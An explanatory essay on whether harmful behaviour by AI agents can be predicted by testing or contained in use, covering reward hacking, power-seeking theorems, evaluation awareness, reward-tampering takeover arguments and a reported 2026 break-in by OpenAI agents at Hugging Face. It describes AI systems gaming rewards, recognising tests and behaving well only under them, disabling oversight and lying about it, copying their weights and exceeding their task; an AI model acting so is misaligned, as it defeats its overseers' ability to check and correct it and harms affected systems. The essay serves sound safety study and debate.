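# Whether dangerous behaviour by AI systems can be predicted and prevented once they are in use

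## What the question asks

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and left to carry out a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and do research. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent takes actions, so its errors can do damage before anyone can step in. Developers therefore test their models before release. The question is how far such tests, or any other evidence, can predict dangerous behaviour once agents are in use, and whether people can prevent the harm. It has been pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

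### From training to use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers by training the model, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not specialised for any particular task.

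The post-training technique that matters most here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who rate answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also train many models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer.

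Developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software called scaffolding. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model writes the next command. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or something stops it.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. When a test involves real actions, they usually run it in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep those actions from affecting anything outside. They may then release the model as a public app, as a paid service that other companies connect to, or as weights that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Many developers also use models inside their own companies. An operational setting is any setting where a system's actions reach real people, accounts or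 infrastructure, including the developer's own network. Once a system is running, a monitor, either a person or another program, can watch its actions or its chain of thought and raise an alarm. Developers collect reports of problems, retrain the model and repeat the process.

These stages overlap. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results look right, but they can judge the results only by the tests they thought to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviours.

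### Reward hacking

The results of reinforcement learning depend on how well the score measures what the designers want. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal set of tests for racing games.

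The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The training algorithm worked correctly by raising the score, and the mistake was using points as a stand-in for racing. Clark and Amodei concluded more generally that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use an imperfect measure that is easy to compute. The two proposed some remedies, such as having agents imitate human players or having people judge the agent's runs, but warned that these might have flaws of their own.

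Reward hacking remains a problem beyond games. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews research showing that it increases as training optimises harder for an imperfect measure. The paper also describes a newer test, ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks whose automatic checks contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass every check only by violating the instructions, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

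Reward hacking is one cause of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A system can also learn the wrong goal when there is nothing wrong with the score used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

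Many current agents show goal-directed behaviour, meaning that when one approach is blocked, they try another way to reach the same result. For example, an agent that finds a file locked may look for a copy and then write to a colleague for access. This is usually what the user is paying for. The term describes only what an observer can see and leaves open what, if anything, is going on inside the system.

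### Capability and propensity

A driver's capability is what she can do when she tries, and her propensity to speed is how often she speeds under given conditions. Whether she can hold a car at 120 kilometres an hour on a mountain road depends on how tight the bends are and how wet the surface is, but whether she does drive that fast depends on how late she is and whether she has noticed a speed camera. A driving test is a fair measure of how well she can handle a car, but a poor measure of whether she speeds, because she takes it with an examiner in the passenger seat.

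Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give the distinction a precise form. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is happening to it, because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough. For any behaviour *v*, they write

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

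which is the probability of the behaviour given the features *π* of the situation and the properties *θ* of the system. To measure a disposition, the evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and maps how the probability changes. If the evaluator varies difficulty, say the number of digits in a sum, the result describes a capability. If the evaluator varies incentives, say whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or whether there are signs of supervision, the result describes a propensity.

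On this account, a single test result shows how a system behaves under only one set of conditions, just as a glass that survives a light tap may still shatter under a harder one. Physicists know to vary the force when they test glass, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI research has no comparable theory and that nobody yet knows, for instance, which features of a situation most strongly bring out deception. Where a behaviour is too dangerous to test directly, they suggest that evaluators work from harmless tasks with a similar structure, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails. This requires knowing which similarities matter, which they call the main scientific challenge.

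Like the driver with the examiner beside her, some models can tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced systems behave differently when they recognise a test. For such a system, the test is one of the features in *π*, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

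### Three questions that people run together

When people ask whether a failure was predictable, they may be asking whether anyone could have foreseen that kind of failure or estimated how often it would happen. They may also be asking whether someone could have stopped the harm even if nobody had done either.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described reward hacking, the kind of failure seen in the boat race, six months before OpenAI reported the boat's behaviour. It gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. Amodei worked on both publications, yet the OpenAI team still assumed that points in CoastRunners would reflect progress in the race. A designer cannot learn from a general description which game will go wrong or how often such failures will happen. The boat was in a video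 game, so there was no harm to prevent.

How often a failure happens is a separate question from what kind of failure it is, and the answer can decide whether a known fault is tolerable. Suppose a developer knows that its agents sometimes delete files they should have left alone. A company that runs a million tasks a day would have about a thousand of these deletions daily if they happen once in a thousand tasks, but only about one if they happen once in a million.

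Stopping harm can require much less foresight. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment does not need to know which clerk will steal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that AI developers train a model to behave well and also design their security as if it were an untrusted insider, by limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Developers can build such barriers without predicting whether or why the model would misbehave, but they still have to judge what it is capable of getting past.

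Casper and Mindermann write that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful behaviour, and also that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. These statements can both be true because prediction and prevention are separate questions. An organisation can fail to predict a behaviour and still have had the means to contain it.

### Accidents, misuse and the size of the harm

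The question concerns unintended harm, which Amodei and colleagues call accidents. It excludes misuse, where an agent causes harm because its user wanted it to, as when a criminal tells an agent to attack a power company. Some cases are close to the line. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page, and an agent working for an innocent user may read and obey them. That case belongs with misuse because the attacker meant harm, even though the user never asked for it.

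Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide unintended harm further. They call it a mistake when the system does not know that its output will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases learned in training. They put structural risks in a separate group, where harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems and no single one is at fault. The wider definition of misalignment, as any mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intended, has the advantage that it can be applied without settling what the boat-racing agent "knew".

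Still, their distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters for prevention. Shah and colleagues hold that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce mistakes, because there is no adversary. They are not as confident about misalignment, where they treat the AI system itself as the adversary. So two people who agree on every detail of an incident may disagree about the remedy, because one considers it a mistake and the other considers it misalignment.

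The question also covers harms of very different sizes. An agent that wipes a database or leaks customer records does limited harm, which the victims can describe, count and often repair. Catastrophic harm is much larger. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The catastrophe that researchers discuss most in this connection is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An agent that can rent computing power, for example, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

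Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI systems on a catastrophic scale. Some find human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch them in time. Limited failures leave records that anyone can study, but a loss of control on this scale has never happened, so arguments about its likelihood have to rest on the separate conditions it would require. Experts also disagree about whether limited failures are early signs of a larger one.

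### Three positions

One position is that systems that plan towards goals will keep causing harm that their developers do not foresee and tests do not reveal. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, comes close to this view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He expects such incidents to become more frequent and says nobody yet knows how to get rid of the behaviour.

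A second position is that current systems lack the capabilities for serious harm of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached this judgement about loss of control, using evidence from before December 2025, and Casper and Mindermann repeated it in July 2026.

The third view is that the failures are ordinary engineering faults that known practices would prevent. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expressed this view when he told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring."

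## The case that planning systems will cause harm their developers do not foresee

Hobbhahn's forecast of more frequent incidents draws on an argument that is older than any language model able to use a command line. Researchers have put it in many ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Training rewards a system for succeeding, whatever method it used.
2. A system that plans searches more routes to success than its designers can list.
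3. Some sub-goals, such as gaining access, gathering resources and staying switched on, help with almost any goal.
4. Tests cover only part of what a system will meet in use.
5. A capable system may recognise a test, and behave well for as long as it lasts.

If rewards, planning and sub-goals work this way, a planner will sometimes reach its goal in a harmful way that nobody intended. If tests also have these limits, they may not reveal this behaviour before release.

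The argument has a modest form and a catastrophic form, and people often switch between them. The modest conclusion is that agents will occasionally wipe a database or break into a server in ways that surprise their developers. The catastrophic conclusion is that some system will permanently take control from people. Both forms use the same five premises, but the catastrophic one needs much stronger versions of the premises about sub-goals and about recognising tests.

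### Success by any route

Few people dispute that training rewards results, as it did with the boat that circled a lagoon instead of racing. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the catastrophic form of the argument, but he lists several more such cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it learned to turn the brick on end and let go.

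Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that a language model is far better at interpreting what people mean by their instructions. Thorstad illustrated this with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours in order to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

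GPT-4o could tell a monstrous method from a decent one when the conversation was about exactly that. This is a fair answer to the cartoon version of the worry but not to the practical version, because it shows only a capability. Whether a model keeps to decent methods when a score depends on the result is a propensity, which a chat about a hypothetical case does not measure. OpenAI's models were very different from the agent with the bucket, yet the company described the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as "a byproduct" of those models trying to solve a security test, according to the Hindustan Times in November 2026.

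Planning gives an AI system more methods to choose from beyond the one its designers had in mind. An agent that takes 20 steps, with five options at each, has about 95 trillion possible routes through its task. Most of them fail, and a weak system will never find the few unusual ones that work. A better planner finds more of these, and people want better planners largely for that reason.

The essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* links the ability to complete long tasks to goal-directed behaviour. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. Long tasks are full of obstacles, so a system that reliably finishes them must have some way around obstacles, and a safeguard can be one such obstacle.

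A designer can block many routes without listing them, so their number is less alarming than it looks. If an agent really has no network connection, none of its 95 trillion routes passes through another company's server. The number of routes is still a problem when the designer has misjudged which connections exist, or when the agent needs the connection to do its job.

How inventive a planner is also depends on how it learned. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, argued in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that systems which only imitate people will produce plans about as effective as people's, even if the imitation requires superhuman cleverness internally. A system that learns by reinforcement has no such limit. Cohen called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid" because most of their ability came from imitation, with a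 small amount of reinforcement learning added. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, particularly for agents, which moves their systems towards the kind that worries Cohen.

### Sub-goals that help with almost any goal

Different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Money is useful both to a person who wants to open a bakery and to one who wants to sail round the world. Similarly, having a password, getting extra computing time or staying switched on would help an agent with a very wide range of tasks.

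For a long time the idea rested on examples like these. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of it into a theorem. They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

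They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward at *s*, *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the power from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Roughly, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there if it were given a random goal.

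Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. If the agent can instead stay in either of two states or move between them, the power approaches 2/3 as *γ* approaches 1, because 2/3 is the average of the better of two draws. A state has more power when it gives the agent more options, and a shutdown state gives it the fewest.

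The theorem connects power to behaviour. Any action is the best choice under some reward function, so the claim has to be about which actions are best under "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle which states carry which rewards, and count the shuffles under which each action is best. Suppose one action opens up a set of futures containing a copy of the futures another action opens up, and the agent can reach neither set in any other way. Then the action with more futures is best under at least as many shuffles as the other.

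For example, an agent scored only on where it ends up might have to choose between switching off for good and entering a room with three places where it could stay for ever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end points. Switching off has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. If the room had 99 places, switching off would be optimal in only one of every hundred ways to assign the rewards. This happens even if the designer does not reward survival itself. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

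The theorem is correct, but it covers only optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent always knows which state it is in. The world must also have a symmetry in which one set of futures contains a copy of another. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and their suggestion that such agents would gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture. They also give a counterexample to the claim that seeking power is always the best policy. In a small world with random rewards, the action leading to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only one time in three, because for most goals it is a detour.

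Another weakness is that the count gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas a company training an agent is at least trying to reward the right thing. The paper also acknowledges this, but adds that rewards that avoid the problem may still be hard to find.

The most damaging objection came from Turner, its lead author, whose essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk) disputes the assumption that a trained system pursues reward at all. In the algorithms that developers use, reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the network's weights. This does not mean that the finished network has reward as its goal. We may therefore learn little about trained networks from a theorem about policies that maximise reward.

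The essay also argues against the method of counting, using a comparison from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. If a network is trained on some sums with four-digit numbers, nearly all the functions that get those sums right get the remaining sums wrong, because there are so many ways to be wrong. Judging by the count, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice it learns to add. Training evidently does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. Turner regrets spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems.

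*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that policies be optimal. It shows that similar tendencies appear in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that someone can direct them towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but it still works by counting settings, so the comparison with addition still applies.

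Turner's essay explicitly leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. In the discussion below it, a reader asked about very long training on outcomes in rich environments, and Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". Such training looked like a side issue in 2024, but in 2026 companies train agents to complete long tasks and reward them for the outcome, so the essay is a better response to fears about chatbots than to fears about agents.

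Thorstad makes a different argument about sub-goals, which distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other values matter too. The catastrophic conclusion requires that agents pursue power so far, and sacrifice so much else for it, that people permanently lose control, and a theorem about keeping options open does not show that they will.

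Thorstad also poses a puzzle for the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Either this gives designers an easy way to retire a dangerous agent, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support as well.

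Direct evidence is thin and mixed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, measured how often an open model called OLMo-3 showed behaviour such as self-preservation, gathering resources or resisting oversight as it went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The rate was 25.0 percent before this stage of training, rose to 46.1 percent around step 200 and fell to 11.8 percent by the end. Preliminary results for a larger version also showed a drop, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. So such behaviour does not simply increase as reinforcement learning continues. However, these results come from one family of models, and the rise midway through training still needs explaining.

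A limited version of the premise still holds. Access and resources are useful for many tasks, and an agent trained to finish long tasks will sometimes pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion, finding some truth in instrumental convergence. It adds that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Other considerations matter more when an agent can gain only a little, such as one more password.

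### What a passed test is worth

No set of tests can include everything that a system will meet in use, and practical limits make this worse. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had days to examine a new model instead of the weeks they used to have. It also reported that researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits.

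Still, incomplete testing is normal. Engineers do not test a new bridge with every possible lorry. A sample of tests predicts well when the untested conditions resemble the tested ones, so partial coverage alone is weak support for the argument. Even a few tests can be very informative, as some arithmetic shows.

Start with a 10 percent chance that a system is unsafe, meaning that it would do serious harm in use. Suppose that an unsafe system would fail any given test with a probability of 20 percent, that the tests are independent, and that a safe system always passes. An unsafe system then gets through one test with probability 0.8 and through 20 tests with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system which has passed all 20 is unsafe is

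(0.1 × 0.8²⁰) / (0.1 × 0.8²⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. Twenty rather feeble tests have cut the risk by a factor of nearly 80.

Now suppose that an unsafe system recognises every test and behaves well each time. It is then certain to pass all 20, as a safe system is, and the calculation becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9). The chance that the system is unsafe is still 10 percent, so the developer has learned nothing about its safety from the tests.

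A case in between may be more realistic. Suppose that one unsafe system in ten can recognise every test, while the others recognise none.

| Ability of unsafe systems to recognise tests | Chance that the system is unsafe after 20 passes | After 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None can | 0.13% | practically zero |
| One in ten recognises every test | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| All recognise every test | 10% | 10% |

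In the middle row, running ten times as many tests hardly helps. The first 20 tests rule out most of the unsafe systems that cannot recognise a test, and passing more tests gives no evidence about the ones that can. The developer needs a different kind of evidence to get below 1.1 percent.

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows the starting chance that a real system is unsafe, or how often an unsafe one would fail a given test, and tests from the same team are unlikely to be independent. But the calculations show how the premises fit together. The claims about rewards, planning and sub-goals are reasons to start with a chance well above zero, and the claims about testing are reasons why passes may not lower it. The calculations also show that uninformative tests do not imply that a system is probably unsafe. In the bottom row the system is still 90 percent likely to be safe,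 but the developer cannot find out by testing whether it is. A failure remains strong evidence of danger in every row.

### Dangerous or uninformative

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, is the best-known statement of the problem. Its five authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They define "long-term planning agents" as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer plans that seem to better serve a given goal over a long time. They argue that safety testing a sufficiently capable agent of this sort is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative.

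The argument is that testers face a dilemma when they try to find out whether an agent would escape human control if it had the opportunity. If they give it a real opportunity, the agent may take it, and the test itself causes the disaster. If they give it a fake one, the test is informative only if the agent does not notice. An agent that notices has a strong reason to behave well until the test is over, because only systems that pass are released.

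In the interview, Cohen granted that tricking the agent might work for years, on all the best systems of the day, and produce hundreds of papers reporting success. Those papers would be irrelevant to the first agent able to see through the trick. A good track record therefore cannot show whether the method is sound or about to fail, because one would expect a long run of good results in either case.

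Why would such an agent want to escape in the first place? The *Science* article points to reward. Giving an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward, and being able to withhold that reward, creates a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. Cohen had worked this out earlier in a paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, which rests on four assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
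- It gathers information whenever the value of knowing exceeds the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the way the reward reaches it.
- Experimenting with this is not extremely costly.

The agent considers whether its past rewards came from doing the task well or from the arrival of a certain signal. It can easily test this by tampering with the signal. If that works, taking control of the signal earns more reward than doing the task. The main threat to its reward is then that somebody will interrupt it, and it can always reduce that risk a little more by using more resources. If a successful takeover is possible, a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably attempt one.

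Turner's objection applies directly to this argument, since a trained network may not have reward as its goal. Cohen and colleagues extend their claim to long-term planners with any goal, but the extended claim relies on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which has the weaknesses already described. Cohen concedes that some long-term planners would be harmless or even magnificent, but says nobody has a solid understanding of which ones they are or how to build them.

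The risk depends a good deal on how far ahead an agent plans. Cohen has proposed an agent that works inside a sealed room and whose reward covers only a single episode. If a person in the room wants to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its actions affect the outside world, but nothing out there could change its reward, so it would have no incentive to interfere. Cohen thinks people could build such an agent, but admits that it would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. Companies want agents that can deal with customers and servers over weeks, which is nearer to the design that the *Science* article warns against.

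Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents until someone finds a way to show that such an agent is safe. They also conclude that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build these agents.

One can accept the dilemma and still think it leaves room for useful work. A test can be informative without offering the agent control of the whole world. If an agent breaks a small rule in a limited test, its developers learn something at little risk, provided the agent did not recognise the test. Developers can also look for evidence that does not depend on the agent's good behaviour, such as what is happening inside the network. The argument is hardest to answer when a system only has to pass behavioural tests to be released.

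### The argument in 2026

The incidents of 2026 have changed how people present the case. Russell used to rely on imagined systems, like the one that gives everybody cancer. The Hindustan Times reported that at a summit in November 2026 he used a real example, the Hugging Face break-in. He said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that similar events "could easily occur in financial markets". He described the general problem as how to "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves".

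Russell calls these events loss of control, which fits the broad use of the term but not the narrower one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The incidents are good evidence for the modest conclusion that planners find harmful routes nobody intended, but much weaker evidence for the catastrophic one.

Axios quotes Hobbhahn as writing in July 2026 that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model will do harm during training or during the company's own tests. If so, even a perfect test just before release would come too late to prevent that harm. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models had begun to recognise when someone was evaluating them. Chan thought that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something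 much smarter than its builders.

*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining agency with superhuman capability. A system could learn persuasion, deception and programming from human examples or reinforcement learning, then outdo people because it communicates faster and can run many copies of itself. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is more reassuring about current systems, but this does not contradict the 2025 paper, which is about more capable ones.

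### How capable is capable enough?

Cohen and colleagues wrote about "sufficiently capable" planners, so a critic can accept most of their argument and still ask when it starts to apply. In an earlier essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen explained that the phrase means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. Such a system would have to withstand every attempt to shut it off, including with conventional weapons, which would require controlling strategically important infrastructure. Cohen did not expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create something more advanced.

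The *Science* article also did not claim that the threshold was near. According to its press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), the authors did not believe that existing systems had existentially dangerous capabilities and thought it "very difficult to predict when they could". Capabilities have grown a great deal since April 2024, but the argument gives regulators no way to tell how close they now are to the threshold.

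When the interviewer pressed for a boundary, Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and estimating how much computation it would take to train a system that had them. As a rough figure for what might be safe, Cohen offered ten to the power of "20 something" arithmetic operations, or maybe "30 something". A limit at the low end would ban systems that already existed in 2024, and one at the high end would allow systems trained with many thousands of times more computation. Cohen's answer is that governments should not wait for a more precise limit.

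The modest conclusion does not need such a threshold, because agents have already broken into real systems by routes their developers did not intend. The missing threshold is a serious gap in the case for the catastrophic conclusion. Someone who places it well beyond present systems can accept all five premises and still expect today's agents to cause nothing worse than break-ins and lost data.

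## The case that current systems lack the capabilities for such harm

Some critics argue that current AI systems are far from capable of causing a catastrophe. The bolder ones claim that these systems cannot cause serious unintended harm at all. Others make the more cautious claim that the systems can wipe databases and break into servers, but could not take control from people and keep it.

The bolder version of this argument has looked weak since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. It also overlooks that the harm an agent can do depends partly on what people connect it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) lists three relevant factors, which are how critical the systems the agent deals with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. An agent with permission to delete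 a hospital's records can do so without advanced capabilities, so a weak agent with wide permissions can do more harm than a highly capable one with none.

The cautious version is much harder to dismiss, and most informed sceptics hold something like it.

### What a loss of control would take

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that are relevant to loss of control. They define each one by what an observer could see, so they do not assume that any system is conscious.

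| Capability | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting alone, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using many tools, in spite of obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting what people believe, want and think |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, how people can modify it, or its setting, such as whether it is in a test |
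| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to believe or do something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

The list is not exhaustive, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems had these capabilities only in early form, "not at levels that would enable loss of control".

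Those who argued that current systems lacked the capabilities for such harm had three main reasons. First, models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it, but they typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Second, agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Third, agents could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In one laboratory study, a model did copy files to a new server after researchers had presented them as its own weights, but surviving on the open internet would be much harder.

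This judgement depends heavily on the need to combine capabilities. To cause such harm, a system would have to use several of them in sequence, over a long period, in the real world, while people tried to stop it.

Seven months later, a United Nations panel seemed to reach a more worrying conclusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief by 40 experts on the Hugging Face incident. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system.

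Much of this apparent reversal comes from a difference in definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the broad sense of loss of control, while the February report uses the narrow one, which does not fit July's events because people stopped the agents. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that the brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. The panel refuses to treat that uncertainty as reassurance. It says that stopping these agents is no assurance that people can reliably control agents even today, which is considerably less reassuring than the February wording.

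The brief also gives a reason to doubt that these problems will fade as systems become more competent, a hope that often goes with the second position. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, competence reduces ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer from a system that lacks the relevant knowledge. But if a system's actions consistently work towards a result the user does not want, better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

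### Whether language models can plan

Some sceptics think the missing capability is planning itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, put the argument as a formula in talks he gave in 2023. A language model writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can no longer be correct. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

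(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a one in 23,000 chance of containing no errors. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time would always go astray over long stretches. In his view, a system that can plan needs a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions before choosing one.

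Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tested whether language models can plan. One of his group's tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, which ordinary planning software solves easily. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the group reported that only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked. Performance fell further when they changed the names of the objects and actions, which should not affect a system that is reasoning about the puzzle. They concluded that the models were retrieving something close to plans they had seen in training.

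Later that year the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The claim that these models cannot plan at all was therefore already doubtful in 2024, although the gap between the two scores suggested that Kambhampati was right about the role of familiarity.

LeCun's formula fails for agents because it assumes that errors are permanent. An agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. For a coding agent, the computer acts much like the outside checker that Kambhampati recommended, which would send a language model's faulty plans back to it.

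But the argument may still apply to an agent that has to avoid being noticed. A computer immediately reports that a program has crashed, but it doesn't tell the agent when an engineer has seen something odd in the logs and is quietly asking colleagues about it. Such an agent also has less room for trial and error, because any failed attempt could give it away.

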